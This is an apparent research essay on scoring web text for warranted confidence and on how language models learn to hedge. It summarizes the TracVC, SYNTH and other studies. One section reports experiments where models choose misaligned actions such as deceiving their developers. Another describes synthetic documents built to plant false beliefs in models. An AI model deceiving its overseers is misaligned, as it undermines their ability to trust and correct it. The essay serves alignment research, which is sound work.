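Edited pairs test whether the scorer reacts in the right direction, but not whether its probability ranges are accurate. Testing the ranges requires claims with known outcomes that the developers didn't use to design the scorer. If the ranges for 400 such claims run from 0.23 to 0.67 on average, between 92 and 268 of the claims should be true, allowing for chance. If 320 are true, the ranges are too low, and the scorer will mark warranted confidence as overstatement.

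A similar test can check the scorer's flags. Suppose the scorer marks 200 claims as too strong, with an average c of 0.95 and an average upper limit of 0.65. If its limits are right, at most about 65% of the claims should prove true, with a standard error of about 3 points. If 90% do, the writers' confidence was more accurate than the scorer's limits. The claims must come from many documents, because claims on one page tend to be right or wrong together.

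*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) offers a template for such a collection. It assembles 45,134 medical claims, of which 20,611 have a four-level evidence grade, 7,188 are labelled true and 7,378 false. The researchers recorded each claim's length and density of hedging words so they could check whether these explain a result. They also included rare combinations, such as true claims with weak evidence, in both the validation and the test set, because these cases distinguish a scorer of warranted confidence from a detector of true statements. The labels depend heavily on a claim's source, so a program could do well by recognising the source, and the researchers had to control for this.

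According to that paper's full title, the strength of the evidence can be recovered from models' internal representations "but not from their stated grades". If so, step 3 might work better by applying a small classifier to the judge's internal representations than by prompting the judge for a number.

Human ratings can test the scorer on claims whose outcomes nobody knows. The scorer's agreement with a person should be compared with the agreement between two people, which was modest even among Haber's trained reviewers. Raters should get the evidence and the claim separately, as the models do, and should be allowed to say they can't judge. If raters say they can't judge the first-hand report but the scorer rates it confidently, the scorer's ranges are probably too narrow.

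### What it would cost

Idahl and colleagues report that their largest propella-1 model, with four billion parameters, annotates 27 documents a second on one H100 GPU. At that rate, a million documents take 10.3 GPU-hours, and 500 million take about 5,150. Nearly all the work is processing input, which averages about 1,860 tokens (words or parts of words) per document, compared with about 145 tokens of output.

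The proposed procedure requires processing much more text. Suppose a document has ten claims and the judge rates each one five times, to average out noise and the effect of the order of the evidence. At 500 tokens per rating, that adds 25,000 tokens per document. At propella-1's reading speed, the total is roughly 150 GPU-hours per million documents, or 75,000 GPU-hours for 500 million. This estimate excludes the rewriting and any search for outside evidence, and it assumes that a four-billion-parameter model can judge evidence well enough.

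Developers could reduce the compute needed by training a small model to imitate the scores, as they do for educational value. Scoring a sample of 200,000 documents in full would take about 30 GPU-hours, and the small model could then score the rest of the corpus with roughly as much compute as propella-1 uses. But a small model that reads each page once may learn which topics and phrases go with good scores more easily than it learns to compare claims with evidence. Developers should repeat the test with edited pairs on the small model, since its scores determine which pages stay in the corpus.

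*Edu-QuRating* (2026) used a scorer based on a four-billion-parameter Gemma model to rate 322.25 million rows of web text on 32 H200 GPUs. It split documents into 512-token chunks and averaged the chunk scores. That suits educational value, but a confidence scorer would need longer passages, because a claim may be in one chunk and its qualification in another.

They then kept only documents above the median on three scores (factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure), which left 16.12%. Requiring documents to be above the median on the new score too would leave about 8% if it were unrelated to the others. Few developers could discard that much text for one property. Removing only the worst pages, or training on them less often, seems more realistic.

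### How a model could learn the wrong lesson

A developer might train a model on the pages that survive, hoping it will learn to match its wording to the evidence. The model could instead learn that people write "may" more often than "clearly", and hedge more on everything.

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) put 50 expressions of certainty or doubt into prompts for language models and found that expressions of high certainty lowered accuracy by 7% compared with expressions of low certainty. On question-and-answer sites in a popular pretraining dataset, markers of uncertainty appeared more often in answers, and markers of certainty more often in questions. The models may have been imitating where people use these phrases, regardless of what the models knew.

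*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) looks for the training text that influences a model's stated confidence. Its method, TracVC, asks a model a factual question, then asks for the probability that its answer is correct. It searches the training data for ten documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the number given. If the question is about Alcatraz, the first group might include a page about Alcatraz, and the second might include an unrelated page that uses the word "confidence".

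The method then estimates how much each document influenced the stated confidence. A gradient records how small changes in a model's numbers would alter its error in predicting a text. When the gradients for two texts point the same way, a training step on one should also improve the prediction of the other. Xia and colleagues compute the cosine of the angle between the gradient for the training document, g, and the gradient for the complete exchange, h:

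influence = (g · h) / (|g| |h|).

A value of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For each question, the researchers compare all 100 pairings of a content document with a confidence document. Over all questions, they divide the number of pairings in which the content document has more influence by the number in which it has less. A ratio below 1 means that confidence-related text has more influence overall.

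| Model | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo2-13B** | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| **OLMo2-7B** | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| **OLMo-7B** | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

A ratio of 0.78 means that confidence-related text won 56% of the pairings for OLMo2-13B, while 1.42 means that content won 59% for OLMo2-7B. The larger model's ratio was below 1 on all five sets of questions. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The gap between the two OLMo2 models is smaller for pretraining documents, which a corpus scorer would filter, than for the post-training examples that developers use to teach a model to answer questions.

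These ratios are weak evidence about causes. The search relies on shared words and examines only 20 documents per question from each body of training text, so it can miss relevant pages that use different words. One document can also contain both kinds of influence. Similar gradients don't prove that removing a document would change the model. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly, and they did not retrain any models to check.

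When the researchers left the stated probability out of the calculation, the ratios hardly moved, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the measure mostly reflects the question, the answer and the request, rather than what led the model to give one probability instead of another.

Even a model that imitated careful writers perfectly could hedge in the wrong places, because an author's hedges reflect her evidence, while a model's should reflect what the model has learned. A toxicologist rightly writes "lead is poisonous" without a hedge, but a model that learns her confident tone and not her facts will make false claims confidently. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples a model's answers, estimates the model's confidence in each assertion,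 adds hedges to match, and trains the model on the rewritten answers. The trained model can still be confident and wrong, but the method addresses the mismatch between a model's hedges and its own confidence, which filtering a corpus does not.

A model may also learn a claim without the doubt expressed around it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that assert false claims. Each document was then given a notice at the top saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notices reduced belief only in the most outlandish claims, even though the models recognised the notices when asked about them. A "may" inside a sentence could work better than a notice at the top, but this result gives no reason to assume that a model trained on "the filter may lower lead" will treat the filter's effect as uncertain.

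### Markers of certainty in SYNTH

The most encouraging evidence comes from text generated for the purpose. *It's All Training* (September 2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Many examples include a reasoning trace, a compressed set of notes before the answer, in which symbols mark individual steps as certain or uncertain. The researchers also designed 20% of the queries to elicit a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because they argue that the corpus would otherwise teach a model that every question has a confident answer.

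The researchers trained four models on SYNTH and asked each one about 500 Wikipedia subjects. Another model split the answers into single facts and checked them against the articles. They then compared answers whose traces contained mostly "certain" symbols with answers whose traces contained mostly "uncertain" ones.

| Model size | Factual score, mostly certain | Factual score, mostly uncertain |
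|---|---|---|
| **56 million parameters** | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| **350 million** | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| **600 million** | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| **13 billion (1 billion active)** | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The symbols carry some information about accuracy in the three larger models, which also stated 15–20% fewer facts when their traces were mostly uncertain. The smallest model stated fewer facts when it was uncertain too, 10.6 instead of 11.7, but it was no less accurate then. So it had learned to write less when uncertain, even though its uncertainty did not predict its errors.

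The largest model also abstained on 67% of subjects outside its training articles, compared with 20% of subjects in them. A model of similar active size trained on web text abstained on only 7% of the outside subjects, though 81% of the facts it gave were accurate because the web had covered many of those subjects.

This shows that models can learn markers of confidence during ordinary next-word training, and that the markers can then track accuracy. It doesn't show that models would learn this from hedges on web pages, which are ambiguous and appear in prose of every quality. SYNTH's traces put explicit symbols beside individual steps, and the model that generated them was given the source passage. The symbols' own contribution is also unknown. Removing the traces entirely lowered the 600-million-parameter model's average on open-ended tasks from 24.3% to 22.0%, and its score on a test of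 truthfulness by 9.1 points, but the traces contain reasoning as well as symbols. Training on traces with the certainty symbols shuffled at random would separate the effect of the symbols from that of the reasoning.

### Filtering documents or adding them

A developer could use the scorer to remove badly worded pages, or use the same procedure to write and check good examples. No one has compared these two approaches for expressed confidence, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Alignment Pretraining* for their effect on how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI systems. They then had each model choose, in thousands of scenarios, between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers.

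One model learned from text without most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. Another learned from the unfiltered text plus roughly 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. The last column below gives results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Misaligned choices | On topics without synthetic documents | After post-training |
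|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered** | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| **Filtered** | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| **Good examples added** | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| **Filtered, good examples added** | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| **Bad examples added** | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Adding good examples had a far larger effect than filtering. The difference held on scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover, and it persisted after post-training. The comparison somewhat favors adding examples, because the synthetic documents closely resembled the test scenarios, while the filter removed both good and bad discussion of AI. General stories about virtuous AI systems worked less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Tice and colleagues ran each condition once. The models trained with added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

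The last row shows that the effects of changing training data can be hard to guess. Adding bad examples made the model worse at first, but after post-training it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. A model that had never read an overstated claim might likewise be slower to recognise one.

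Filtering probably works even less well for confidence than for discussion of AI. A blocklist can remove most pages about a topic, but every page expresses some degree of confidence. If 30% of pages overstate their claims, and a filter removes 60% of these along with 10% of the others, overstated pages still make up 16% of what is left.

A developer could add examples to the corpus, which would avoid the need to judge all of it. The examples would cover many subjects and come in sets like the edited pairs, where one passage follows evidence from twelve homes with "may" and another follows evidence from four thousand with an unhedged claim. Because models absorb plausible falsehoods from synthetic text even when it carries a notice, the passages should describe real studies, or products that obviously don't exist. These examples would directly teach a model to match its wording to the evidence,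 though it could learn to do so only in passages that resemble them.

### The untested links

Each step from scoring pages to changing a model rests on an assumption. Nobody has published a test of whether a combined scorer can measure warranted confidence across ordinary web pages, or whether filtering by that score changes how a model hedges. It is also unknown whether a model that can match a writer's wording to the evidence on a page would match its own wording to the information it has learned. SYNTH suggests the last step is possible with purpose-built markers, and TracVC gives a weak reason to doubt that it happens by default.

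Post-training may undo whatever pretraining achieves. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which methods such as learning from human feedback changed models' stated confidence, even when task performance improved. The persistence that Tice and colleagues found concerns a different kind of behaviour and may not extend to hedging. Developers could also work on post-training directly, as *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) proposed, by adding more expressions of uncertainty to the human feedback data and checking those data for overconfidence.

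An experiment with four models could test most of this. The first would train on pages that the scorer chose, the second on an equally large set chosen at random, and the third on a set chosen by counting hedges. The fourth would train on the unfiltered text with matched examples added. Comparing the first and third models would show whether the full procedure achieved anything that a word list couldn't. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took roughly 20,000 H100-hours, so four similar runs would take about 80,000.

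Starting from an existing model would take less compute. Tice and colleagues also tried adding their examples at the end, in one billion tokens of extra training, half of them synthetic. After post-training and without any special instruction, that model made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had seen examples throughout and 35% for the unfiltered model. If compute scales with the amount of text, a run of that length takes about 36 H100-hours plus post-training, so a university group could run dozens of variants.

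The experimenters would then need two tests besides counting each model's hedges. They should ask questions with known answers and check, within each subject, whether a model hedges more on the answers it gets wrong. They should also show it new studies of different strength and check whether it words its claims more confidently when the evidence is stronger. A model that says "may" twice as often on every question would fail both tests, even though a count of hedges would make the training look successful.
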